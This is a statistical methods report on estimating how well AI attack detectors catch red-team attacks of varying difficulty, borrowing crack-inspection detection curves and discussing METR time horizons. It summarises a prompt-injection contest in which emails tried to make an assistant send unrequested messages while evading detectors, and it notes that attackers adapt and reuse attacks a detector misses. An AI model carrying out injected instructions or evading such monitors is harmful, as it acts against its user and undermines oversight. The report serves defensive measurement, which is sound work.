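# Estimating detection and success probabilities from red-team tests of AI systems as a function of attack difficulty

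## Red-team attempts, detection probability and attack difficulty

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. For AI systems, the red team writes inputs meant to make a chatbot give forbidden advice or an automated assistant act against its user's interests. Some teams have a second AI model write the inputs. Red teaming began as a search for kinds of weakness, and testers reported what went wrong in writing. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), testers increasingly use it to produce numbers as well, often an attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks judged successful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats that rate as a standard metric across the literature.

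A rate of this kind depends heavily on which attacks the team happened to try. Engineers who inspect aircraft and reactors for cracks faced the same problem decades ago, and they replaced the single rate with a curve that gives the probability of finding a crack of each size. The same statistics can be used to estimate the probability that an AI system's defences detect an attack at each level of difficulty, although the fit is imperfect.

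### What an attempt records

An attempt is one recorded try by an attacker against the system. (A series of attempts by one attacker, in which later ones draw on earlier results, is a campaign.) The record contains the input, the system's response and a verdict on whether the attack achieved its goal. The verdict comes from a judge, which may be a person, a rule that searches the response for certain words, or another language model. Many systems also have a detector, a separate program that monitors the traffic and flags signs of an attack. In that case, the record also includes whether the detector flagged the attempt.

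The two entries describe different events, and a large public contest shows how far apart they can lie. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, had participants attack a simulated email assistant by sending it emails written to make it send out a message that its user had never requested. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, escape the detector and cause the assistant to send a message with the right address and content. The organisers logged each stage separately. In the first phase about 363,000 emails reached the assistant, with these results (the middle column follows by subtraction):

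| | Assistant sent the complete message | Assistant did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21,400 | 161,600 | 183,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 177,000 | 180,000 |

The defences flagged about half of the emails. Only 3,000 of the unflagged emails succeeded, less than 1% of all emails. Most unflagged attacks failed because the assistant never tried to send anything. The assistant carried out the full instruction for about 12% of flagged emails but under 2% of unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the goal. But the counts pool 40 combinations of model, defence and email setting, so part of the gap may come from differences between those combinations.

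The contest rules counted the 21,400 flagged but completed attacks as failures, which is fair if a flag blocks the action. But if the flag only alerts a human reviewer who reads it an hour later, the message has already been sent, and the same data would contain 24,400 successes, or 6.7% of the emails instead of 0.8%.

Red-team tests are used to estimate two unknown probabilities. Detection probability is the probability that the defence flags an attack, given that the attack takes place. Attack success probability is the probability that an attack achieves its stated goal. It equals one minus the detection probability only if every unflagged attack succeeds and every flagged one fails. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, the attack success rate for those attempts is 40%, which is an estimate of the attack success probability. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the attack success probability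 has no definite meaning until the testers specify what counts as success, which attack goals they are drawing from, and what constraints the attacker works under.

### Why one pooled rate misleads

Two red teams can test the same detector, count correctly, and still report different detection rates because they tried different mixes of easy and hard attacks. If a detector catches 95% of easy attacks and 20% of hard ones, a team that tries 80 easy attacks and 20 hard ones will on average see 76 easy and 4 hard attacks flagged, a detection rate of 80%. A team that tries 20 easy attacks and 80 hard ones will on average see 19 easy and 16 hard attacks flagged, a rate of 35%.

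In symbols, if $D(d)$ is the detection probability at difficulty $d$ and $w(d)$ is the share of the test's attacks at that difficulty, the expected pooled rate is

$$R = \sum_d w(d)\,D(d).$$

The detector determines $D$ and the testers determine $w$, and nobody can recover either from $R$ alone.

Pooling easy and hard attacks can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a second detector catches 85% of easy attacks and 50% of hard ones. On the first team's mix it scores 78%, slightly below the original detector's 80%. On the second team's mix it scores 57%, and the original scores 35%. An attacker who is free to choose will send hard attacks, and the second detector catches two and a half times as many of those as the original.

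This effect appears in published results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) ranks guard models, which are language models trained to work as detectors, by overall accuracy on 1,445 prompts from 12 attack categories. The best scores 85.3% and the worst 38.0%. ShieldGemma-9B scores 54.7%, which is a weighted average of its accuracy on harmless prompts (95.9%) and harmful ones (32.2%). These figures imply that about 65% of the prompts were harmful. If 10% had been harmful, the same model would have scored about 90%. The paper reports accuracy on both kinds of prompt, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much a model's score depends on the mix.

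### The detection curve in aircraft inspection

Inspectors use electric currents, ultrasound or fluorescent dye to look for cracks in engines and airframes without damaging the parts, a practice called nondestructive evaluation. The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) briefly describes how the field came to use a curve relating crack size to detection. Early studies divided the number of cracks found by the number inspected, which gave one rate for all sizes. Since large cracks are easier to find, analysts then grouped the cracks by size and computed a rate for each group. But with 60 cracks in six groups of ten, each group's rate can change only in steps of ten percentage points. With fewer and larger groups, the rates are steadier but each covers a wide span of sizes. Analysts therefore assumed a smooth mathematical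 relationship between size and detection and used all the results together to estimate its shape.

The handbook grew out of a working group from the mid-1980s. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, a page by the handbook's main author, Charles Annis, lists members from the US Air Force, the University of Dayton Research Institute and the engine makers General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Garrett. Their draft circulated for years before the Air Force published it in 1999. A second edition followed in 2004 and a thorough revision in 2009. Annis calls the draft the de facto world standard. He is not a neutral source, but evidence from other fields supports his claim. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017) describes how nuclear operators use such curves to show regulators that they can find flaws in steam generator tubes.

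According to the Department of Defense, a test in this tradition aims "to determine the largest crack the system can miss", rather than the smallest it can detect. An airline learns little from one lucky find of a tiny crack, because the larger cracks that inspectors miss are what endanger the aircraft. Similarly, in tests of AI systems, catching one subtle attack matters less than the easiest attack that still gets through with some regularity.

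The handbook also describes a perfect inspection as a step function, in which the probability of detection is zero below the critical crack size and one above it. An inspection that flags every part has a detection probability of one, but it is useless because it does not distinguish a dangerous crack from a scratch.

### Reading the curve

A detection curve gives detection probability as a function of difficulty:

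$$D(d) = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{an attack of difficulty } d \text{ takes place}).$$

An attack's difficulty is a number that is higher when the attack is harder for the defence to detect or resist, so the detection curve for an AI system falls as difficulty increases. Inspection engineers plot a similar curve, called a POD (probability of detection) curve, against crack size $a$, but theirs rises because bigger cracks are easier to find. Difficulty always refers to the defence's task, so an attack that took its author five minutes can still be very hard.

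Analysts can estimate the curve from hit/miss data or score data, each of which has its own regression method. Hit/miss data record only whether the defence detected the attack. Score data record the detector's continuous output, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how suspicious an input looks. In inspection, the counterpart of this score is signal strength, written $\hat a$, and engineers call such data "$\hat a$ versus $a$" data. Analysts can convert scores to hits and misses by choosing a decision threshold and counting every score above it as a hit, but this conversion is irreversible and discards information that would make the estimated curve more precise.

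Engineers usually summarise the curve by a few points on it:

| Symbol | Meaning for an AI system | Counterpart in inspection |
|---|---|---|
| d50 | difficulty at which detection probability is 50% | a50, the crack size found half the time |
| d90 | difficulty at which it is 90%; lies below d50 | a90, which lies above a50 |
| d90/95 | 95% confidence bound on d90, on the low side | a90/95, the bound on the high side |

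To illustrate the last row, suppose a test gives a best estimate of 4.0 for d90 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. About half of all such estimates are too high, so the analyst also computes a lower bound, say 3.1, using a procedure whose result is at or below the true d90 in 95% of similar tests. The analyst can then defend a claim of 90% detection up to difficulty 3.1. Inspectors use an upper bound instead, because for them the cautious assumption is a larger crack. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) traces the 90 and 95 figures to an arbitrary choice about how conservative to be, but notes that using them remains best practice.

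These detection probabilities are hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless cases that the detector flags. Lowering the decision threshold raises both the detection curve and the false-positive rate, so each curve applies to only one threshold. In the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated each classifier to keep its false-positive rate below 5%. Even a 5% rate can produce far more false alarms than detections when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 messages are attacks, a detector with a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-positive rate will flag, on average, 9 attacks and about 500 harmless messages, so under 2% of the flagged messages will be attacks.

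### The conditions, and where AI systems strain them

The inspection methods require equipment whose output can be reduced to a score or a hit or miss, which AI detectors easily provide. Four other conditions are harder to meet. The first, second and fourth come from the Department of Defense, and the third comes from Statistical Engineering's conditions for the accompanying software.

1. The target must have a measurable property, such that other targets with the same measure produce the same output. This rules out shapeless damage like corrosion unless somebody finds a suitable measure for it. Attacks on AI systems have no agreed unit of difficulty, and when Abdelnabi and colleagues designed four levels of it, the first level, with only two emails for the assistant to read, had the lowest success rate against one of their two models.

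2. The inputs must be correct: the recorded size is the true size and the recorded response is the true response. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out on inspection to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

3. The curve must run the whole way between zero and one. A detector that flags some harmless text will flag some of the hardest attacks by the same accident, and a detector with a blind spot will miss some easy ones, so the curve may level off before it reaches either end.

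4. The test conditions must be representative of those in real use, down to the choice of inspectors, whom the handbook wants picked at random instead of for their skill. Attackers, unlike cracks, respond to the defence: one text classifier in the email contest caught 60% of the first phase's working attacks but only 43% of those from the second phase, which participants had written against strengthened defences.

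### Published applications

A limited search in October 2026 found no published work that applies these inspection methods to AI red teaming. It did find work on the reverse case, where AI is the inspector. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) uses a hit/miss curve to compare human and machine inspectors of ultrasonic data, and *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) applies a similar analysis to a program that looks for cracks in steel bridges.

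Two lines of work on attacks come close to estimating success as a function of attack difficulty, without drawing on the inspection literature. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against one another in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. For a fixed target, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve in the capability gap between the two models, measured by the general benchmark MMLU-Pro. Inspection curves have the same shape but plot detection instead of success. The capability gap also describes the two models rather than the individual attack, so every attack by the same attacker on the same target sits at the same point on the horizontal axis, however subtle or crude it was.

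The other comes from educational testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, adapts item response theory, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The AI model replaces the student, the attack replaces the question, and resisting the attack counts as a correct answer. The resulting curve falls as attack strength rises, just as a detection curve does. However, an attack's strength is estimated from how a sample of models fared against it, whereas a technician can measure a crack's length under a microscope, to a thousandth of an inch, before any inspector sees the part.

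## Fitting a detection curve to hit/miss results

Suppose a red team makes 61 attempts on a system, using attacks rated from 0 to 10 for difficulty, and records a 1 when the detector flags the attack and a 0 when it doesn't. A straight line fitted to these points would, if extended far enough, predict probabilities above one or below zero. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to a transformed probability that can take any value.

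### Odds and log-odds

The odds of detection are the probability that the defence flags an attack divided by the probability that it doesn't. A detection probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four flags for every miss. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 mean odds of 1 and 0.25. Odds cannot be negative, but their natural logarithm, called the log-odds or logit, can take any value. Swapping the probabilities of a hit and a miss changes only the sign of the logit, so a detection probability of 0.8 gives ln 4 = 1.386 and 0.2 gives ln 0.25 = −1.386.

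Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of detection fall along a straight line as difficulty rises:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(d) = \ln\frac{P(d)}{1-P(d)} = \beta_0 - \beta_1 d$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the log-odds at difficulty zero, and $\beta_1$ is the amount by which they fall with each further unit of difficulty. For crack size, the minus becomes a plus. Solving for the probability gives the S-shaped curve

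$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0-\beta_1 d)}}.$$

The difficulty at which detection probability equals $p$ follows from the straight line:

$$d_p = \frac{\beta_0 - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\beta_1}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so d50 is $\beta_0/\beta_1$. At $p = 0.9$ the logarithm is ln 9, or 2.197, so d90 lies 2.197/$\beta_1$ below d50. A large $\beta_1$ means the detector goes from catching nearly everything to catching nearly nothing over a short range of difficulty.

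### A worked curve

Annis and Gandossi (2012), in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, a report for a network of European nuclear operators, simulated thousands of inspections from one known curve. In it, the log-odds of finding a crack of size $a$ are −6.907 + 34.534$a$, with size in arbitrary units. Substituting $a = 0.3 - 0.02d$ moves that curve onto a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, where the largest cracks become the easiest attacks:

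$$\operatorname{logit} P = 3.453 - 0.691\,d$$

The curve is useful here because Annis and Gandossi also published how precisely a test of 61 targets would estimate it, though the curve does not describe an actual AI detector.

| Difficulty | Log-odds | Odds of detection | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.45 | about 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 1.82 (d90) | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.38 | about 4 to 1 | 80% |
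| 5 (d50) | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | −2.07 | about 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 10 | −3.45 | about 1 to 32 | 3% |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the odds of detection by $e^{-0.691}$, almost exactly one half. But the probability of detection falls by 17 percentage points from difficulty 5 to 6 and by about three from 9 to 10.

### Maximum likelihood

In a real test, the analyst doesn't know the coefficients and estimates them by finding the pair that makes the observed pattern of hits and misses most probable.

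If the curve gives an attack a detection probability of $P$, a flag multiplies the likelihood by $P$ and a miss multiplies it by $1-P$. For example, the worked curve gives probabilities of about 0.80 for a flag at difficulty 3, 0.33 for a flag at difficulty 6 and 0.89 for a miss at difficulty 8, so the likelihood of all three results is about 0.24. A flat curve with 50% detection at every difficulty gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the worked curve fits these three results better.

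Products of many probabilities become tiny, so analysts add logarithms instead. With $y_i = 1$ for a flag and $y_i = 0$ for a miss, the log-likelihood of $n$ attempts is

$$\ell(\beta_0,\beta_1) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln P(d_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-P(d_i)\big)\Big].$$

No formula gives the maximum directly, but statistical software finds it in a few iterations. At the maximum, the curve predicts as many flags as the team recorded, and the predicted flags have the same average difficulty as the recorded ones.

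Multiplying the probabilities is only right if the attempts are independent. Red-team attempts often aren't, because many of them are variations on one idea.

### Confidence bounds

Repeating the same 61 attempts would produce a different pattern of hits and misses, and so a different d90. The two common ways to express this uncertainty can disagree enough on hit/miss data to change the conclusion.

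The likelihood-ratio method compares other pairs of coefficients with the fitted pair. Pairs with a slightly lower log-likelihood fit the results almost as well, and pairs with a much lower one are implausible. For a two-sided 95% interval on one quantity, such as d90, the analyst keeps every pair whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This threshold is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Each remaining pair defines a curve with its own d90, and the lowest and highest of these values are the bounds of the interval.

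The Wald method approximates a 95% confidence interval for d90. It calculates a standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, then extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

For 61 targets spread evenly across the range, the likelihood-ratio bounds of Annis and Gandossi convert to −0.67 and 3.26 on the difficulty scale, around a best estimate of 1.82. The lower bound, d90/95, is below the bottom of the scale, so a team with these results cannot support a claim of 90% detection for any attack it rated, even though its best estimate is 90% detection up to difficulty 1.82.

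The covariance matrix in the same report gives d90 a standard error of 0.91, so the Wald interval runs from 0.04 to 3.60. Based on this interval, the team could barely claim 90% detection for even the easiest attacks.

The Wald interval for d90 has the wrong shape because it is symmetric, while errors in the slope affect d90 unevenly. At the fitted slope of 0.69, d90 is 3.2 points below d50. If the true slope is 0.45, the gap is 4.9 points, and if it is 0.93, the gap is 2.4. Overestimating the slope therefore shifts d90 about twice as far as underestimating it by the same amount, and it is the more dangerous error because it makes d90 look higher than it is.

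The Wald bound also depends on which quantity the analyst gives a symmetric interval. If the analyst uses the log-odds at each difficulty and then finds the difficulty where the lower limit reaches 90%, the same matrix gives −1.26 instead of 0.04. Likelihood-ratio bounds are the same however the analyst writes the equation.

Gandossi and Annis, the US inspection handbook's main author, therefore build their hit/miss bounds from the likelihood ratio. They also checked the bounds at realistic sample sizes. In repeated sets of 10,000 simulated tests, each with 61 targets, the bound fell on the safe side of the true value about 96% of the time, slightly above the nominal 95%.

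### Other links, and the logarithm of difficulty

The logit is one of several link functions, which transform a probability so that it can be modeled as a straight line in $d$. The probit link sets $P = \Phi(\beta_0-\beta_1 d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The complementary log-log link sets $\ln(-\ln(1-P)) = \beta_0-\beta_1 d$, and its curve is asymmetric.

That last formula follows from a simple mechanism, in which a detector scans a long conversation and flags all of it if any passage triggers the detector. If the number of triggering passages follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, the probability of at least one, and therefore of detection, is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. When $\ln\lambda$ decreases linearly with difficulty, this gives the complementary log-log curve.

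Forcing all three curves through the same d50 of 5 and the same d90 of 1.82 shows where they differ:

| Link | d = 0 | d = 3 | d = 8 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 97% | 80% | 11% | 3% |
| Probit | 98% | 79% | 11% | 2% |
| Complementary log-log | 99% | 77% | 20% | 10% |

The logit and probit curves are so close here that a few dozen attempts are too few to tell them apart. At difficulty 10, the complementary log-log curve gives a detection probability three times that of the logit curve, so choosing it on weak evidence could make a defence look much better against hard attacks than it is.

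Annis and Gandossi recommend the logit for inspection data. They find the probit too sensitive to odd results where the detection probability is near zero or one. This makes sense because the probit has thinner tails, so a miss where detection was supposedly certain shifts its fit more. They also distrust asymmetric links. They argue that when the data seem to need one, the cause is often a detection curve that never reaches zero or one, which a different link doesn't fix.

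Analysts must also decide whether to use difficulty itself or its logarithm. With the logarithm, each doubling of difficulty multiplies the odds by the same factor, $2^{-\beta_1}$. This suits a measure that spans several orders of magnitude, such as time from seconds to hours. The logarithm makes little sense for a 0–10 rating, because a 6 isn't necessarily twice as hard as a 3 and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Annis and Gandossi give no general rule and base the choice on the data. Both versions have two coefficients, so an analyst can fit each, compare their log-likelihoods, and check both curves against the observed rates in bands of difficulty.

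### When the fit breaks

The fit fails when the hits and misses don't overlap in difficulty, which statisticians call perfect separation. Suppose the detector flags every attack rated 4.2 or lower and misses every attack rated 4.9 or higher. Any curve that drops steeply between those ratings fits well, and a steeper one always fits better, so the likelihood keeps rising as $\beta_1$ grows and never reaches a maximum. Software typically stops after a set number of steps and reports a huge slope with an even larger standard error, which makes Wald bounds meaningless.

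The best remedy is to run more attempts between 4.2 and 4.9. If that is impossible, the analyst can use a penalised likelihood that the statistician David Firth proposed in 1993 to reduce bias in small samples:

$$\ell^*(\beta) = \ell(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det I(\beta)$$

$I(\beta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the attempts provide about the coefficients. A nearly vertical curve predicts almost every outcome with near certainty, so the information shrinks towards zero and the penalty outweighs any gain in fit. The slope therefore stays finite. For attacks of a single difficulty, for example, Firth's method estimates the detection probability from $k$ flags in $n$ attempts as $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, so ten flags out of ten give 95.5% instead of 100%. With separated data, however, the size of the slope depends partly on the penalty, and a team that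 reports the slope should say so.

The fitted slope can also have the wrong sign, sometimes by chance, so that harder attacks appear easier to detect. Annis and Gandossi list this among the problems with tests that have fewer than 60 hit/miss targets, along with fits that fail to converge. About 0.4% of their simulated tests with 31 targets produced results that stopped the software, even though the data came from a known curve and the targets were centred on its midpoint.

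The other explanation is that the ratings don't measure what makes an attack hard for this detector. An interval for the slope helps to tell the two explanations apart. In the worked example the slope is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.16, so it is more than four standard errors from zero. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with a flat curve, which may reach 90% detection only at an extreme difficulty or never. The data then give no finite bound on d90, and forcing the slope to be positive would only hide this problem.

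Floors and ceilings do their damage more quietly, because the software returns a plausible answer. A detector may miss some easy attacks because the system cut a long input short before the detector read it, and accidental flags can keep the curve above zero at the hard end. Two more parameters can describe this:

$$P(d) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0-\beta_1 d)}}$$

In this equation $\gamma$ is the floor, and $\lambda$ is the probability of missing even the easiest attack. Psychologists who test perception of faint lights or sounds call $\lambda$ the lapse rate, because an observer may blink or press the wrong key. With no floor and a lapse rate of 5%, the d90 of the worked curve falls from 1.82 to 0.82. If the lapse rate is 12%, detection never reaches 90%, so d90 doesn't exist.

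A two-parameter fit can represent a lapse only by flattening the whole curve. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% detection for ten easy attacks and the detector misses one. The log-likelihood of those ten results is −6.9, compared with −3.3 under a curve that predicts 90%. The difference of 3.7 is almost twice the drop of 1.92 that marks the edge of a 95% interval, so a single miss can change the fit substantially. The flattened curve understates detection of easy attacks and may overstate detection of hard ones.

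Red teams can measure the floor separately by running the detector on harmless cases. The lapse rate is harder to measure, because estimating a rate of 1% or 2% takes many very easy attempts, which red teams rarely make. Inspection engineers sometimes assume a value instead. Annis and Gandossi cite a 1982 study of reactor vessels that capped the detection probability at 99.5% to allow for human error.

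### METR's time horizons

The best-documented use of this regression on AI systems comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR gives AI models tasks to complete, mostly in software, none of which are attacks on a defence. The same statistics apply with a completed task in place of a flagged attack, because both become rarer as difficulty rises.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take people from about a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. (Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty is a separate matter.) Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Where a task had a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues converted it to success or failure using a threshold that represented human performance.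 They modelled the probability of success on a task of length $t$ as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

This is the detection curve with $d = \ln t$, $\beta_1 = \beta$ and $\beta_0 = \beta\ln h$. The parameter $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. It plays the role of d50. The horizon for any other probability $p$ is

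$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

so the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. Kwa and colleagues didn't report horizons at very high success rates such as 95%, because they had too few tasks to measure them with confidence.

Kwa and colleagues computed their confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap instead of either method above. Their tasks fall into families of similar tasks, and attempts on the same task resemble each other, so treating every attempt as independent would make the intervals too narrow. The bootstrap draws a random set of task families, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve to the resulting data. They did this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread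 of the refitted horizons. They also weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size, to stop large families from dominating. A red team whose attacks fall into families could do the same.

In its Time Horizon 1.1 release of January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and published these estimates, among others:

| AI model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
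| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The intervals are wide, and widest for the strongest model, because few tasks are long enough to show where it starts to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for five of those. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, has carried a warning since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according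 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The January figures also contained a mistake, which METR corrected in March. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, the software had been adding a penalty on $\beta^2$ that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Firth's penalty is useful when the data alone don't give a finite slope, but METR's data didn't need a penalty, and adding one distorted the results most for models near the edge of the task suite.

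The same note demonstrates the lapse problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Both changes occurred because the fitted curve was steeper without the stray failures.

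METR also tried other shapes, including one that capped success at 99.5% and several with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and two in the 80% horizon. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it, a logistic model with a single slope for all AI models performed best. In an independent reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a shared slope also beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. A shared slope is worth trying when a red team tests several detectors on the same attacks, especially if each detector has faced only a few dozen attempts.

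Nguyen and Fithian are more critical of the straight line. They replaced it with a flexible curve that could bend but never reverse direction, and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video understanding. A red team's difficulty ratings could easily have the same problem, which would be visible in a plot of observed detection rates by difficulty but not in a table of coefficients.

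Because the curve has only two parameters, results at one end also affect the fit at the other. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve below the observed rates for shorter tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that better performance on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Similarly, a detector that starts catching more of the hardest attacks could end up with a worse d90, because the new hits flatten the curve. A team that cares mainly about d90 should check how well the curve fits the results near that point.

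A 50% success rate at a given difficulty can come from a mix of tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across the data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Similarly, a detector with a d50 of 5 may catch some attacks of that difficulty every time and miss others every time, and an attacker who finds one it always misses can reuse it.

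## Fitting a detection curve to detector scores

At a decision threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as hits. Hit/miss regression ignores the difference, although the higher score suggests that the detector would also have caught a somewhat harder attack. A red team that saves the raw score of every attempt can fit a line to the scores and calculate the detection curve from that line. The resulting curve is more precise for the same number of attempts if the scores meet the method's assumptions, but scores from AI detectors often don't meet them.

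### From a line to a curve

The method assumes that the score $y$ falls along a straight line as difficulty rises, with random scatter around it:

$$y = b_0 - b_1 d + \varepsilon$$

Here $b_0$ is the average score at difficulty zero and $b_1$ is the drop in score per point of difficulty. The error $\varepsilon$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, so $\tau$ measures how much attacks of the same difficulty differ in score. Ordinary least-squares regression estimates $b_0$, $b_1$ and $\tau$.

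The detector flags an attack when $y$ exceeds the threshold $t$. At difficulty $d$ the scores have mean $b_0 - b_1 d$ and standard deviation $\tau$, so the probability of a flag is

$$P(d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b_0 - b_1 d - t}{\tau}\right).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $b_1$ gives the detection curve in its usual form:

$$P(d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_{50}-d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d_{50} = \frac{b_0 - t}{b_1}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\tau}{b_1}$$

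This is the probit curve from the hit/miss method. Its midpoint, d50, is the difficulty at which the line crosses the threshold, because half the scores at that difficulty are above the threshold. Its spread, $\sigma$, is the scatter of the scores converted into points of difficulty, and d90 is 1.28$\sigma$ below d50.

In an invented example, a detector's scores are log-odds, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The fitted line is $y = 4 - 0.8d$ with $\tau = 1.2$, and scores for harmless cases average −2 with the same spread. The curve's spread is then 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. At a threshold of 1, d50 is 3.75 and d90 is 3.75 − 1.92 = 1.83. A harmless case must score 2.5 standard deviations above average to trigger a flag, which happens 0.6% of the time.

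| Threshold | d50 | d90 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.58 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.83 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 4.8% |
| −1 | 6.25 | 4.33 | 20% |
| −2 | 7.50 | 5.58 | 50% |

Every row comes from the same line, so comparing thresholds takes no new attempts. If the team had recorded only hits and misses at a threshold of 1, it would have to rerun the attacks to see what happens at 0. Each drop of one in the threshold raises d90 by 1.25 points but adds more false positives than the last. The Department of Defense recommends choosing a threshold from a plot of this trade-off that also shows the confidence bound on a90.

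Under the same assumptions, a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the average harmless score. For a 90% chance of detecting an attack, its average score must be another 1.3 standard deviations above the threshold, or 4.4 above the harmless average. In the example, only attacks up to a difficulty of about 0.9 have average scores that high.

The required gap is wider when the line is uncertain. Koshti (2019), at NASA's Johnson Space Center, used simulated signals in *Assessing reliability of NDE flaw detection* to derive a rule of thumb for tests with few flaws. His gap for the same two targets was 4.67 standard deviations, which he multiplied by 2.25 to allow for having only ten flaws, giving 10.5. Even the easiest attacks on the invented detector score only five standard deviations above harmless cases on average, so none would meet this rule. Koshti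 presents the rule, which is deliberately conservative, as a cheaper and less rigorous substitute for a full analysis.

### Bounds by the delta method

The estimate of d90 combines three estimated quantities, each with its own error. The delta method approximates the combined error by replacing the formula for d90 with its tangent at the estimates. With a single parameter, the standard error of the result is the parameter's standard error multiplied by the slope of the tangent. With several parameters, the calculation uses their covariance matrix. For uncensored scores it reduces to

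$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d_{90}) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y_{90}) + 1.28^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau)}{b_1^2},$$

where $\hat y_{90}$ is the height of the fitted line at d90. The first term is uncertainty about the line and the second is uncertainty about the scatter.

Suppose the red team made 41 attempts on the invented detector, at quarter-point steps from 0 to 10. At a threshold of 1, the variance of the line's height at d90 is 0.076 and the variance of $\hat\tau$ is 0.018, which gives d90 a standard error of 0.40. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.83 − 1.645 × 0.40, or about 1.16, so the team can claim 90% detection up to that difficulty.

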